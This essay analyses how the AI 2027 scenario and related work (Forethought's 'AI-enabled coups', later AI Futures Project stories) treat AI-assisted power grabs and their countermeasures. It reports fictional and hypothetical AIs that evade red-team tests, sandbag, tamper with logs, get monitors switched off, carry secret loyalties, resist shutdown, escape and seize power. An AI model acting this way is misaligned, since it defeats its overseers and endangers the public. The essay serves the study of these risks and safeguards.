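One premise is that the AIs obey whoever heads the chain of command. This would be false if the AIs were misaligned, in which case the usurper would carry out a coup and the AIs would keep the power. It would also be false if they put the law above any boss, and then the President or CEO could no longer seize power just by giving orders. Plotters could still give the AIs a secret loyalty, but they would have to tamper with the training themselves instead of telling the AIs to do it, which takes more people and leaves more evidence. In November 2027 the Spec is vague but seems to put company leadership at the top, so the premise roughly holds. Outsiders might not be able to check this in a real company. When the AI Futures Project discussed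 a later scenario about a CEO's takeover, it pointed out that companies weren't required to publish a Spec or even to have one.

The argument also assumes that the usurper no longer needs human cooperation. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, and his colleagues Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which naturally spreads power through society. As long as a ruler needs these people, they can resist by refusing to fire, leaking the plan or going on strike.

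In the scenario's own timeline, this premise is false when the box appears in November 2027. Someone plotting to seize power then would have excellent advice from AIs but very few robots. Even in May 2028, the American robot army is still much smaller than human armies, though its technology is far more advanced. Human workers are still installing the factory equipment while AIs watch them through cameras and tell them what to do.

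A robot coup might not need many robots. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The political route needs even fewer, because officials and voters can keep cooperating as long as they don't know whom they are helping. In the AI 2027 scenario, a political takeover is therefore the more plausible danger in 2027, and a robot coup becomes realistic only some time in 2028.

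The last premise is that no rival has comparable AI. If one does, the usurper's opponents can ask the rival's AI to check the advice they get, look for hidden loyalties or plan a defense. His political edge would shrink, and he couldn't count on his machines to win. In the story, the November merger makes this premise true within the United States by shutting down the leading competitors, but China's DeepCent has AI about as capable as OpenBrain's in December. A Chinese AI would do little to protect American voters, though, and fear of it is the main reason Americans accept the merger.

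Domestic rivals also have drawbacks. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes several leading American companies that each put speed first because slowing down means losing to the others. When OpenBrain gives its AI a form of reasoning that humans can't read, a competitor called NeuroMorph quickly does the same. A third company, Elaris Labs, keeps its AI's reasoning readable because it values its reputation for reliability. Rivals could also collude, as the CEOs in AI 2027 do when they join the merger.

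### Why nobody acts in November

The would-be usurpers in AI 2027 don't call their plans a takeover, even in private. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe an executive and the President who each plan to act before the other does, and each has a valid concern about the other. Both put off deciding what comes next. The executive will "figure out the rest later", and the President will look for a longer-term solution after his executive order.

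The next footnote cites a real example of such fears, an email that came out in the *Musk v. Altman* lawsuit. In it, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI told Elon Musk and Sam Altman that he shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship. Sutskever concluded that they shouldn't create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator either. The executive in AI 2027 has the same kind of fear and decides to seize control first.

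People who believe they are preventing a coup won't be put off by warnings about coups, and the warnings may even encourage them. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* described a cynical version of prevention in which leaders install their own allies to supervise the AI companies, so that if a coup does happen, it is at least their side that wins. (The commenter didn't endorse this.)

In the scenario, nobody seizes power because people have scruples, they fear betrayal by allies or AIs, and the new model's reasoning is readable. Plotters would also have to deceive the alignment researchers, who are trying to save everyone's lives.

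Most of these obstacles weaken within months. Allies matter less as AIs take over their work, and the fear that the AIs will betray the plotters fades as alignment improves. The emergency that makes deceiving the alignment team reckless also passes. By February 2028 the most capable model no longer reasons in a way that humans can read. Scruples are the only obstacle that doesn't depend on the technology, and they vary with who is on the committee. Plotters who decide to wait are probably right that their chances will improve, unless the committee's rules hold them back.

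### The countermeasures

AI 2027 doesn't present a power grab as inevitable. It argues that if developers can align AIs to particular people, they can very likely also align them to the rule of law. In a constitutional crisis where the law is truly unclear, the AIs could follow their best interpretation of it or leave the matter to the human military.

Somebody has to decide what the law means, and whoever trains the AIs can influence how they read it. Having the AIs stay out of the conflict works well as long as human soldiers can settle it, but if robots do most of the fighting, whichever side has the few remaining human troops wins.

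Some politicians worry about AI refusing military orders. At a House subcommittee roundtable on AI, Representative John McGuire of Virginia was concerned that a model's conclusions about moral behavior might lead it to stop American forces from taking lethal action, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. A narrow rule against helping with coups would partly address this concern, because an AI could refuse to surround the Capitol without refusing to bomb an enemy. But the AI would still have to tell the two kinds of order apart, possibly while its commanders are lying to it.

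Another proposal is to red-team military AIs extensively before deployment by trying to get them to help with a coup. The scenario shows how this can fail. OpenBrain tests Agent-4 with traps that are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. A secretly loyal AI could do the same. Davidson and colleagues expect hidden loyalties to be especially hard to find when the company that built the AI is far ahead of the people who inspect it. Red-teaming is more promising against an AI that is merely too obedient, because it has no reason to hide its obedience.

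For superintelligent advisers, the box proposes transparent principles for how the AI chooses its advice. These would let an opposition party complain about a rule that favored the government, but they wouldn't prove that the AI follows its principles. A slightly worse campaign plan is very hard to recognize as sabotage if no human could have written a better one.

Sharing the adviser widely would keep any one faction from having much better capabilities than everyone else. The usual objection is that it gives more people access to something dangerous. When testers ask Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do, it offers plans for an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. Kokotajlo and Lifland respond in a footnote that Safer-3 can easily find a way to give both campaigns access without risking misuse. This is plausible for campaign advice, which doesn't require knowledge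 of biology, but less so for cyberattacks or weapons design, where the same knowledge helps people both defend themselves and attack.

The box therefore suggests instead allowing particularly powerful capabilities to be used only while many humans, with the help of their own AIs, are watching. But the watchers may all depend on the same model. The committee members, for example, need AI assistants to get through the logs. If somebody has made the underlying model loyal to himself, ten members using ten copies of it have no independent check. A separately built monitor would help a lot, but the merger has left OpenBrain without a domestic competitor to build one.

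All of these measures must also withstand attempts by the people they constrain to remove them. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. They reply that nobody can remove some of them alone, and that others are harder to drop if they impose little burden and people understand the reasons for them. They also think that leaders might only contemplate a takeover when they see a clear opportunity. This fits the scenario, in which the would-be usurpers wait for an opportunity, but it applies less to somebody acting out of fear of a rival.

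### How coups and misalignment interact

The CEO's scheme for the next generation of AI is almost the same as what Agent-4 attempts for itself. In both cases, the people in charge approve a new model without knowing whose goals it has. Readable reasoning helps against both because it lets researchers see an AI thinking about how to deceive its overseers, whether the AI is acting for itself or for an executive.

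In AI 2027 this protection doesn't last long. Safer-3 uses an architecture closer to Agent-4's, and humans can't follow its reasoning, so they rely on Safer-2 to follow it for them and on each later model to oversee the next. Humans can benefit from this chain long after they stop understanding the models, as long as Safer-2 is honest. If somebody has corrupted Safer-2, the corruption passes to each later model, and the models report that all is well. The roughly three months in which humans can still read the most capable model are therefore an unusually important time to look for hidden loyalties.

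Davidson and colleagues list several other safeguards that work against both dangers: alignment audits, openness about what the AIs can do, monitoring for suspicious activity, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. They also suggest that the risk of coups might persuade the world to slow down if evidence of misalignment is too weak to do so.

Slowing down doesn't automatically reduce both loss of control and concentration of power, though. In AI 2027, it leads to the merger that removes OpenBrain's domestic rivals. In July 2026, the scenario's authors instead recommended a verified slowdown that all the major powers agree to, with several companies in several countries developing AI gradually. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they argue that this would reduce both risks.

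Successful alignment makes an AI takeover less likely, but it also helps a would-be dictator by giving him AIs he can trust.

### Would a human takeover make an AI takeover less likely?

If a dictator ended the AI race, he might also remove much of the pressure that leads companies to build misaligned AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* used this point to respond to Davidson and his colleagues, who had written that coups would deserve more work even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on them. The commenter argued that if that ratio were right, a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen to humanity.

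If an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value and a human takeover would destroy 10% of it, a coup that rules out an AI takeover is an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%. At a 30% chance, for example, the expected loss is 30% without a coup and 10% with one. The commenter believed that most people who had thought a lot about the risk would put the chance above 10%. The calculation also assumes that coups are no more likely in worlds where things would have gone well than in worlds where AI would have taken over.

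Finnveden, one of the report's three authors, agrees that an AI takeover would be much less likely after a successful coup. The race within the country would be over, and the coup would be evidence that the AIs were aligned, since they were capable of taking over a country and handed the power to the person who asked for it. But he rejects the assumption that coups are spread evenly across worlds where alignment goes well and worlds where it goes badly. A usurper can't easily use humans to keep his AIs under control, because most humans oppose what he is doing. He has to trust the AIs, and if they are misaligned, they can keep the power for themselves. Coups that leave the human in power therefore happen mostly in worlds where alignment was going well anyway. If the chance of an AI takeover in those worlds was only 5%, the coup gives up 10% of the future to avoid an expected loss of 5%.

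Another participant doubted that the remaining risk would be much lower, because the race with other countries would continue and a misaligned AI that had found it useful to work through a human might keep doing so until it was strong enough to do without him. Finnveden replied that a country whose AI is capable of a coup could probably also end the international race if it had a big lead, but he conceded that this fails if the race is very tight. He also noted that the disagreement is partly about definitions. If a ruler believes he is in charge but his AIs are nearly certain to end up in control, the situation could count as either a human or an AI takeover.

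At least in AI 2027, the case for a coup as protection against AI takeover looks weak. The race is very tight in late 2027, so a coup that winter would probably not have ended it. The alignment work was also unfinished, and a usurper would have had to rely on Safer-1, which is misaligned and safe only because humans are reading its thoughts, while having a strong motive to stop that monitoring.

The figure of one tenth is also open to dispute. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that future AIs may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would, though he calls the piece a rough research note. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter recalled that various people on the forum had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover is probably better in expectation. Another copy of the discussion contains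 an argument for preferring the human even if Davidson is right about the average AI. It holds that people know much less about what an AI's values would be than about a human's, so the worst cases could be much worse, and that an AI that has taken over is unlikely to be an average one.

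## Where the scenario's coup material came from

People who ran AI companies were worrying about an AI dictatorship years before AI 2027. The scenario's evidence for this is a September 2017 email from Ilya Sutskever, which Kokotajlo and Lifland quote at some length in *Footnotes*. Sutskever wrote it when he, Musk and Altman, all co-founders of OpenAI, were arguing over who would control the company. Sutskever said OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) He warned against a structure that would let Musk become a dictator and pointed out that the founders could choose one that avoided this.

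In the November 2027 chapter, people have been discussing a takeover behind closed doors "for at least a decade". A decade before the story's date is 2017, the year of the email. So AI 2027 presents the danger as an old one that insiders already knew about. One email can't show how common the worry was. The quoted passage is also about control of a company, and doesn't explain how somebody would go from that to controlling a country.

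Some of the other ideas had also appeared in writing before AI 2027. The power-grabs box links to *AGI and Lock-in*, which Lukas Finnveden wrote with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in 2022. They argued that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals and keep pursuing them for an extremely long time, which is much of why a ruler with loyal AIs would be so hard to remove. AI 2027 also calls secretly loyal AIs "sleeper agents" and links the phrase to a technical paper from January 2024. But the fullest account of how a coup might work came out at almost the same time as the scenario.

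### Forethought's report

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published *AI-enabled coups* on 15 April 2025, twelve days after AI 2027 came out. Davidson and Finnveden had done most of the research while working at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, so the project began well before it was published.

The report is about AI that beats top human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Davidson and his colleagues acknowledge broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive, but they note that many researchers and industry leaders consider it plausible within five or ten years, and they think it likely enough to be worth studying. They calculate that if AI were as efficient as the human brain by 2030, companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock.

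They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy, whether or not alignment succeeds.

Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors, the first of which is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader. Such loyalty can arise without anybody planning a coup. In one of their examples, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but management persuades everyone that these would hurt productivity. The AI will later comply if an executive tells it to put a secret loyalty into its successor. In another example, the military trains its AIs to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first.

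These mistakes are easy to make because leaders have legitimate authority. An AI that constantly second-guesses its commander isn't much use, and it may not know enough to judge whether an order is illegal. War or another emergency would also leave less time to get the rules right.

The next risk factor is secret loyalty. In April 2025, Davidson and his colleagues thought it would be very difficult to build one into a prominent AI system undetected, because the known methods took a lot of technical work and produced deception that was easy to discover. They expect this to change as AIs become better at hiding their aims and replace the human developers who might have noticed. They concede that detection will improve too, but say outside auditors might still lag behind the company or lack enough access to its models and data.

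The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful AI. Rising costs, AI that speeds up its own development, and government centralization could all reduce the number of leading projects. Access could also narrow inside each project. Many employees currently use the best models because their work requires it, but they would lose that access if AIs took over the research. A CEO could also demand unrestricted and unmonitored use for himself, perhaps arguing that it makes him more productive. He might even have a secretly loyal model do badly on tests to hide its capabilities from outsiders.

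The report also includes a short story that combines all three. In 2030, the US government merges advanced AI development into "Project Prometheus" under Dr. Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. Reeves fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, and his private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The military buys drones and tanks that run on those systems. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Like the executive in AI 2027, he starts by trying to stop someone else from misusing AI.

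### Routes to a coup, and the remedies

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to carry out a coup with military AI. A leader could give orders to machines that obey him over the law, or a developer could activate a secret loyalty in the machines. Somebody with far better hacking tools than everyone else could disable some of the military's machines and take over others. Finally, somebody could build a private force quickly and in secret, which works even if the state's own military has no autonomous weapons. In their example, the government tries to break up a company that already owns a huge number of factories and robots, and the CEO has the robots manufacture an army of tiny drones.

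AI could also help with traditional coups, over 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010. If most officers relied on the same AI for strategic advice, a few plotters could hack it and have it tell them all simultaneously that the coup had broad support and had already succeeded. Coups often work by creating this impression, so the plotters might not need robots.

A head of state could move more slowly by using cheap AI labor to enforce neglected laws against his opponents. He might also have less reason to keep citizens content if the government relied on taxes from AI companies, as already happens in some countries that rely on natural resources.

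Under the proposed remedies, AIs should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or get around a project's security. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and militaries should use AI from several independent projects. More speculatively, autonomous weapons could be barred from firing at the country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could be used against a domestic uprising. They could also have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation.

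Companies would then need ways to enforce the rules, even against their own executives. Davidson and colleagues recommend splitting development among different teams and giving auditors access to training data and code. They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of a model right after training, so people can later check whether anyone has altered it. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a loyalty inserted during training, so they want the audits as well.

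The last group of remedies would spread power more widely. Legislators from all the major political parties would learn what the best AIs can do, and AIs would alert independent parties if anybody asked for help with a coup. Davidson and his colleagues want strategic advice to be widely available, but they would restrict weapons research and have several government bodies monitor it.

They call the current risk "alarmingly high" and believe that countermeasures could make it very low if work begins immediately, though they are quite uncertain about which rules would work best. Both estimates are judgments, since nobody has observed a coup with AI this advanced.

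### Coup risk as a reason to slow down

When Davidson announced *AI-enabled coups*, he suggested that the risk of coups might persuade people to slow AI development where the risk of AI takeover doesn't. This is plausible for people who find it hard to believe that an AI would want power. They already know that some politicians and executives want it, and they can accept the argument about coups without deciding what goals an AI might develop.

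Whether this leads to a slowdown depends on how people respond to the fear. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought that leaders who believed in the risk might instead speed up the race between the United States and China. Another participant agreed that fear of the other side seizing power can make people want more power themselves, but pointed out that only one person or a small, tight group can win that way, and that any given person's chance of winning is tiny. Davidson and his colleagues similarly argue that even powerful leaders should want the paper's safeguards as long as they don't know who will be in a position to take over.

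That argument works well for a senator or a general who expects to be a bystander, but much less well for the CEO of the leading company, who has a decent idea of who will be in a position to seize power. Davidson and colleagues also expect that, under military competition, people could easily dismiss a warning about coups as theoretical and speculative. In AI 2027, people dismiss warnings about misalignment in the same way. I therefore expect coup risk to persuade some people who are unmoved by the risk of AI takeover, but not necessarily the people who decide how fast to develop AI.

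### How closely the two works match

The power-grabs box contains a compressed version of much of Forethought's argument, but leaves out several routes and safeguards.

| | *AI-enabled coups* | AI 2027, power-grabs box |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A head of state uses his role as head of the military to demand obedient AIs | The President makes the same argument as commander-in-chief |
| Secret loyalty | A CEO has his AIs put it into the next generation, which passes it on | The same method |
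| Is that illegal? | Possibly not, so AIs need a separate rule against it | Probably not, and AIs should refuse to help change future AIs' goals secretly |
| Exclusive access | Weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy | Mainly political and strategic advice |
| Hacking military AIs | A separate route to a coup | Not mentioned |
| Secret private army | A separate route to a coup | Not mentioned |
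| After the takeover | The ruler replaces even his closest allies with AIs | The same |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Recommended | Not mentioned |

The row on legality is better evidence of a link between the two works than robot armies, which two groups thinking about AI and coups could easily both come up with. Both works make the fairly specific point that an AI trained to follow the law might still help with a secret loyalty and so needs a separate rule, and they use the same example. That would be a surprising coincidence, though it doesn't show who thought of it first.

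Shared wording can also come from a third source. Both works, for instance, refer to a "country of geniuses" in a data center, a phrase Kokotajlo and Lifland credit to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

The scenario's own contribution is mostly the politics. Davidson and colleagues generally describe one plotter who succeeds, while AI 2027 has a group of potential plotters who watch each other, argue over an election and might eventually give up power. The November merger also creates a single national project, which Forethought's report recommends avoiding unless other risks make it necessary. The report lists conditions for making such a project safer.

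OpenBrain's committee meets some of those conditions, since it has formal rules for the AIs and its senior members check each other. But the report also recommends oversight by legislative committees and courts, ideally with allied countries involved, and the committee has none of this.

### Links, dates and shared readers

The box ends by referring readers to "this report" for more analysis, and in the AI Futures Project's PDF edition of AI 2027 the link goes to *AI-enabled coups*. The link was there by 3 July 2025, but it is unclear whether it was there on 3 April, because the report wasn't public yet. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with a popular podcast, introduced his interview with Davidson by saying that the paper had launched that day. The AI 2027 team may have added the link after 15 April, or they may have known the address in advance. They have edited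 the website since publication, for example to add the note about the title in November 2025.

They are much less likely to have added the coup material itself later. The committee's rules and the argument over campaign advice both depend on members fearing a power grab, so much of the Slowdown ending would be unexplained without that fear.

A link for further reading doesn't establish where the ideas came from. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, states in its acknowledgments that it draws heavily on Forethought's report, but the box in AI 2027 has no such statement.

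The acknowledgments are better evidence of contact. The AI Futures Project thanks about 80 people by name for reviewing AI 2027, including Finnveden, Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill. Davidson isn't on the list, but he may have read the text too, since hundreds of people reviewed it and the list names only some of those who agreed to appear. Davidson and colleagues thank 38 people by name, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. Six people appear on both lists: Joe Carlsmith, Holden Karnofsky, MacAskill, Sören Mindermann, Shulman and Helen Toner.

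Members of each team had therefore commented on the other's work, and several of the same outsiders had commented on both. But neither list gives the dates or content of the comments, so it is unclear whether Finnveden, for example, suggested much of the power-grabs box or commented only on the forecasts of computing power.

Some of the scenario's ideas may have come from Forethought. Besides the coups report, AI 2027 links to three works on Forethought's website: a proposal for an international AI project, a report on rapid AI progress, and *AGI and Lock-in*. The AI 2027 team writes that they "basically agree with" the rapid-progress report's treatment of how a robot economy would grow.

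However, the scenario's team also had its own sources. The AI Futures Project reports that in some of its tabletop exercises the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. Having watched this happen repeatedly, the team would not have needed Forethought to learn that a company could become too powerful, and may even have passed the idea to Forethought. The simplest explanation is that both works came from a fairly small community that had been discussing the problem for some time, with Forethought doing the more detailed analysis and AI 2027 putting it into a story.

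AI 2027 didn't originate the concern, but it could have introduced it to many people. Even in August 2025, the introduction to AXRP's *46* (2025), an interview with Davidson, still described misalignment as the usual concern of people worried about AI catastrophes, and coups as a risk that could be comparably important. But Forethought was also reaching some of the same audience directly, beginning with the 80,000 Hours interview on the day of publication. Somebody who started worrying about coups in late April 2025 could have got the idea from either work, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

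## What the same group wrote afterwards about power

In AI 2027, several people consider seizing power, but nobody does. On 21 October 2025, a little over six months after AI 2027 came out, the AI Futures Project published *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story in which the chief executive succeeds. Alex Kastner wrote it while working with the group through MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. He presents it as one of a few stories that seem to him about equally likely.

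Kastner also reports that the team views the "extreme consolidation of power" in the Oversight Committee as a "less-than-desirable component" of its earlier ending. This wording is mild, but more critical than the project's plot summary. Rodriguez and Cox of 80,000 Hours described the ending much more harshly in their 2026 introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, writing that AI 2027 ended in extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". The scenario left open whether the committee would give up control.

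### A CEO who acts before the committee exists

Kastner's story depends on four assumptions. Developers solve alignment in time, so the AIs have the goals their makers intended. Checking those goals is harder, so nobody notices a coup in progress. One company and one country have a commanding lead. The CEO is hungry for power and takes it when he sees a chance, though Kastner leaves readers to judge this last assumption.

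Kastner admits to some tension between alignment being solved and nobody being able to check it. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure they had given it the right ones. Alignment could be solved but uncheckable if the training method works and no test can prove that it does. But then the CEO also has to take the AI's loyalty on trust. Kastner thinks it is fairly common at frontier AI companies to expect alignment to be both solved and uncheckable, although safety researchers there are more pessimistic about solving it.

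In July 2027, OpenBrain's CEO expects the government to start paying attention soon and push him aside. He can't build a secret loyalty himself and doesn't dare ask his engineers. But Agent-3 already does most of the company's AI research, and he has a private copy that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. The copy concludes that it needs access to certain databases and computing clusters, and that someone has to switch off some monitors temporarily.

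The CEO already has many of the necessary permissions. In August he gets the rest from a few submissive employees by telling them about a secret investigation into insider threats. This sounds reasonable because the company has recently discovered Chinese spies. Copies of Agent-3 then train OpenBrain's models on a corrupted dataset. When Agent-4 comes online, it appears to follow the Spec but serves the CEO.

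Later that year, the President creates an Oversight Committee that votes on company decisions, and the CEO has to give up his special access. But the members are voting on how to use an AI that works for him. When a few members consider a power grab of their own, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. The committee's rules in AI 2027 would not have helped much here, because they restrict what members can do to future AIs, and the CEO corrupted this one before the committee existed.

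Early in 2028 the President merges the other American AI projects into OpenBrain. The CEOs of those projects distrust OpenBrain's CEO and insist on having their own AIs examine his. The government agrees, but OpenBrain is three to six months ahead, and its newest model, Agent-5, recognizes the tests and hacks the equipment, so the examiners find nothing. Officials attribute the other CEOs' remaining suspicions to envy, and they are partly right.

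The CEO takes power without a coup in the usual sense. Agent-5 writes speeches for anyone ambitious, but it writes better ones for him and his allies, and it sabotages his rivals at a few important moments. It also gives him slightly better coverage on social media. An ally of his wins the 2028 election and makes him a special adviser, after which he gradually replaces the other advisers with loyalists. Kastner compares him to a shogun and the President to an emperor who has the title but no power. Chinese diplomats negotiate the division of space with the CEO, and then the two countries' presidents hold a ceremony. Congress might survive for a very long time in a ceremonial role.

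(Kastner's earlier draft had a military coup instead. He dropped it because an AI that could beat the human military with robots could probably also manage something less heavy-handed.)

Most people in this scenario are prosperous and at peace, but Kastner warns that a real dictatorship of this kind could be far worse, with a more repressive police state or even genocide.

### The team's odds and safeguards

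The team's guesses for the probability that a CEO uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, conditional on avoiding an AI takeover. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50% would therefore get an overall probability of 1% to 10%. The range covers only a single CEO, so it excludes a committee like the one in AI 2027, as well as presidents and other heads of state, whom Kastner considers plausible usurpers. He says the probability is larger if small groups count too, but he doesn't give a figure. The tenfold spread within one small team suggests that nobody there has a reliable way of estimating the probability.

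Kastner thinks a CEO is less likely to take over if alignment is so difficult that solving it requires a slowdown coordinated by the government, because officials would then be watching what happens inside the company. This is roughly the situation in the Slowdown ending, which helps explain how the same group could write both stories.

He and the team believe that an "appropriately concerned government" could stop insiders from making AIs loyal to themselves, and that this would be much easier than preventing misalignment. They would start with transparency rules, so that the government and the public know what is happening at the companies. By the time AIs can hide their goals and align their own successors, they think every employee should be under oversight that nobody can tamper with. Even the CEO would get only the access the job requires, and sensitive access would need several people's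 approval.

They also suggest requiring all sufficiently powerful AIs to follow the Spec, including those used only inside the company. This would rule out the CEO's private copy of Agent-3. Ideally, no single person or AI would understand the whole monitoring system. The private copy could plan the scheme because it knew the development process very well from its job of keeping the CEO informed.

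These measures address the weak points in the story, but a government would have to impose them before it had seen most of the reasons for them. The White House begins to take AI seriously in August 2027, the same month in which the CEO acts. The requirement to follow the Spec also assumes that the Spec is sound. Kastner notes that a CEO could edit the internal version so that conflicts between its rules are resolved in his favor, and publish a summary that doesn't mention this.

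He hopes the danger to usurpers themselves might deter them. From the outside, a CEO who seizes power with loyal AI looks the same as an AI that exploits a CEO and turns on him later. One commenter added that a secretly loyal model has to get around monitoring and pass hidden goals to its successor, and could use the same skills to pass on any other goals. The commenter guessed that training a model to scheme for the CEO would also make it more broadly misaligned.

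### Whether subtle manipulation would be enough

The main objection in the comments was to the last part of the story. One commenter doubted that slight sabotage and slightly biased media could multiply the odds of a CEO becoming dictator by more than ten. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise a one-in-a-thousand chance to only about one in a hundred. The commenter argued that many people push hard for their own side in politics and tend to notice when something nefarious is making them lose. The commenter didn't think TikTok had ever been in a position to install a much more pro-Chinese candidate in this way. A bigger effect would require fairly blatant manipulation followed by a huge cover-up.

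Kokotajlo replied that Agent-5 is a collective of millions, so it might need only the political skill of a top human. He argued that a million robots could beat an army even if each was only an expert fighter. Kastner added that Agent-5 could tailor its nudges to individuals, and that the CEO starts out with power and prestige. Another participant then pointed out that AI 2027 rates Agent-5 as "wildly superhuman" at politics by December 2027. The objector, who had overlooked this, corrected the comment and said manipulation by such an AI had a better than even chance of succeeding.

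They therefore mostly agree about the AI in the story, but the objection still applies to a weaker AI. Their agreement also depends on how much extraordinary political skill can achieve, which nobody has been able to observe. Another commenter distinguished nudging large categories of people, which researchers had studied quite a bit, from persuading particular individuals to do particular things, for which the commenter saw no evidence. Kastner's CEO has to do both, because he must become popular with millions of people and win over a President.

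A separate comment on the AI Futures Project's blog asked for six more scenarios. One would explore whether a CEO could get around good security against insiders. Three others would feature loyalties that the company's leaders know about, a President instead of a CEO, and a few evenly matched companies of which only one or two have power-hungry leaders. A fifth would involve milder methods, such as privileged access or a biased Spec. The sixth would show a power struggle inside a small group like the Oversight Committee, which would fill the largest gap in AI 2027's story.

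### Three companies, then one committee again

The group soon took up the idea of evenly matched companies, though without the power-hungry leaders. In early 2026 Steven Veld, who also worked with the AI Futures Project through MATS, wrote *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* Lifland and Kokotajlo were heavily involved in deciding what happens. The scenario differs from AI 2027 in two main ways. OpenBrain begins 2027 only a month ahead of two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

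Competition gives the government a second AI good enough to check the first. After a memo about Agent-4's misalignment leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other under the Energy Department's supervision. Agent-4 has tampered with its logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the results look ambiguous to human scientists. Even so, the White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and has it shut down. A similar test fails in Kastner's story, where the rival AIs are months behind. Having several companies therefore helps much more if their AIs are close in capability.

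More people also see the evidence. The public receives a redacted version of the test report, and some congressional committees receive the full one. Congress has by then passed a law requiring companies to submit their frontier models to the Energy Department for security testing, after a NeuroMorph model removed a safety check from hospital software and four patients died. In AI 2027, by contrast, Congress issues subpoenas that achieve nothing.

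This lasts less than a year. In October NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, partly because of concern about OpenBrain's safety practices. By November China has moved ahead, and the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. The White House then sets up an Oversight Committee of government employees and company leaders to make all decisions important to national security. Although nobody has plotted to seize power, the country again has one dominant project, now under a different company, and one small committee.

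The new committee is somewhat more open than the one in AI 2027. America's closest allies, including Japan, Germany and France, get seats but can vote only on certain high-stakes decisions, such as any that might give the United States a decisive advantage in a global conflict. The United States also offers 15% of its AI computing power to countries that accept inspections. It makes these concessions because it has to compete for the support of other governments with Agent-4, which has escaped and is offering them its services.

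More than a dozen countries choose Agent-4, partly to avoid depending on the United States. This makes them more independent, but it also gives a misaligned AI access to their militaries. Giving AI to many governments therefore spreads power among people only if the AI does what those people want.

In December, Agent-4 and the main Chinese AI, which is also misaligned, have enough weapons to bargain with. The AIs agree that the Chinese one will get half of the universe beyond Earth and Agent-4 a quarter. Elara-3 will manage the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Apart from the AIs, only top American officials know about the deal. No small group of humans ends up controlling everything, because two misaligned AIs have taken three-quarters of space. On Earth, countries later join a world government led by the United States.

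Veld was surprised that his ending was so close to the Slowdown ending. He had tried one version without an AI to enforce the treaty, and another in which that AI upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether this reflects a real feature of the situation or his own lack of imagination. He had also made alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent than in AI 2027, so competition alone doesn't explain the better oversight in the middle of the story.

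### Plan A and the committee compared

A commenter on Kastner's scenario asked why the group had dismissed cooperation with China. The reply was that the AI Futures Project was working on a big project about that, which would explain how the two countries could coordinate without unverified trust. The result, *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, came out in July 2026. The announcement describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", which reverses the warning in AI 2027. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that it is the least bad plan he knows of.

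In the scenario, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The slowdown is meant to reduce concentration of power, as well as job losses and loss of control over AI. The authors argue that anyone worried about concentration of power should prefer the plan to the status quo, except the people who would otherwise end up with the power. They expect the leading AI companies to oppose it for that reason.

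Plan A differs from the committee model most obviously in having several companies in several countries build AI slowly, instead of a single merged project. Somebody who corrupted one company's AI would still face other AIs of similar strength. Because the companies have to publish their research, those that fall behind can catch up fairly easily. This should keep the gaps between companies small, which is what made competition useful in Veld's scenario.

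Outsiders can't read the committee's logs. Under Plan A, companies would reveal "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios, so that outside groups could check their work. Scott Alexander explains in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that data centers training AI would report basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, to a public database. It would also have to be possible to prove that the data centers are running the code they claim to run.

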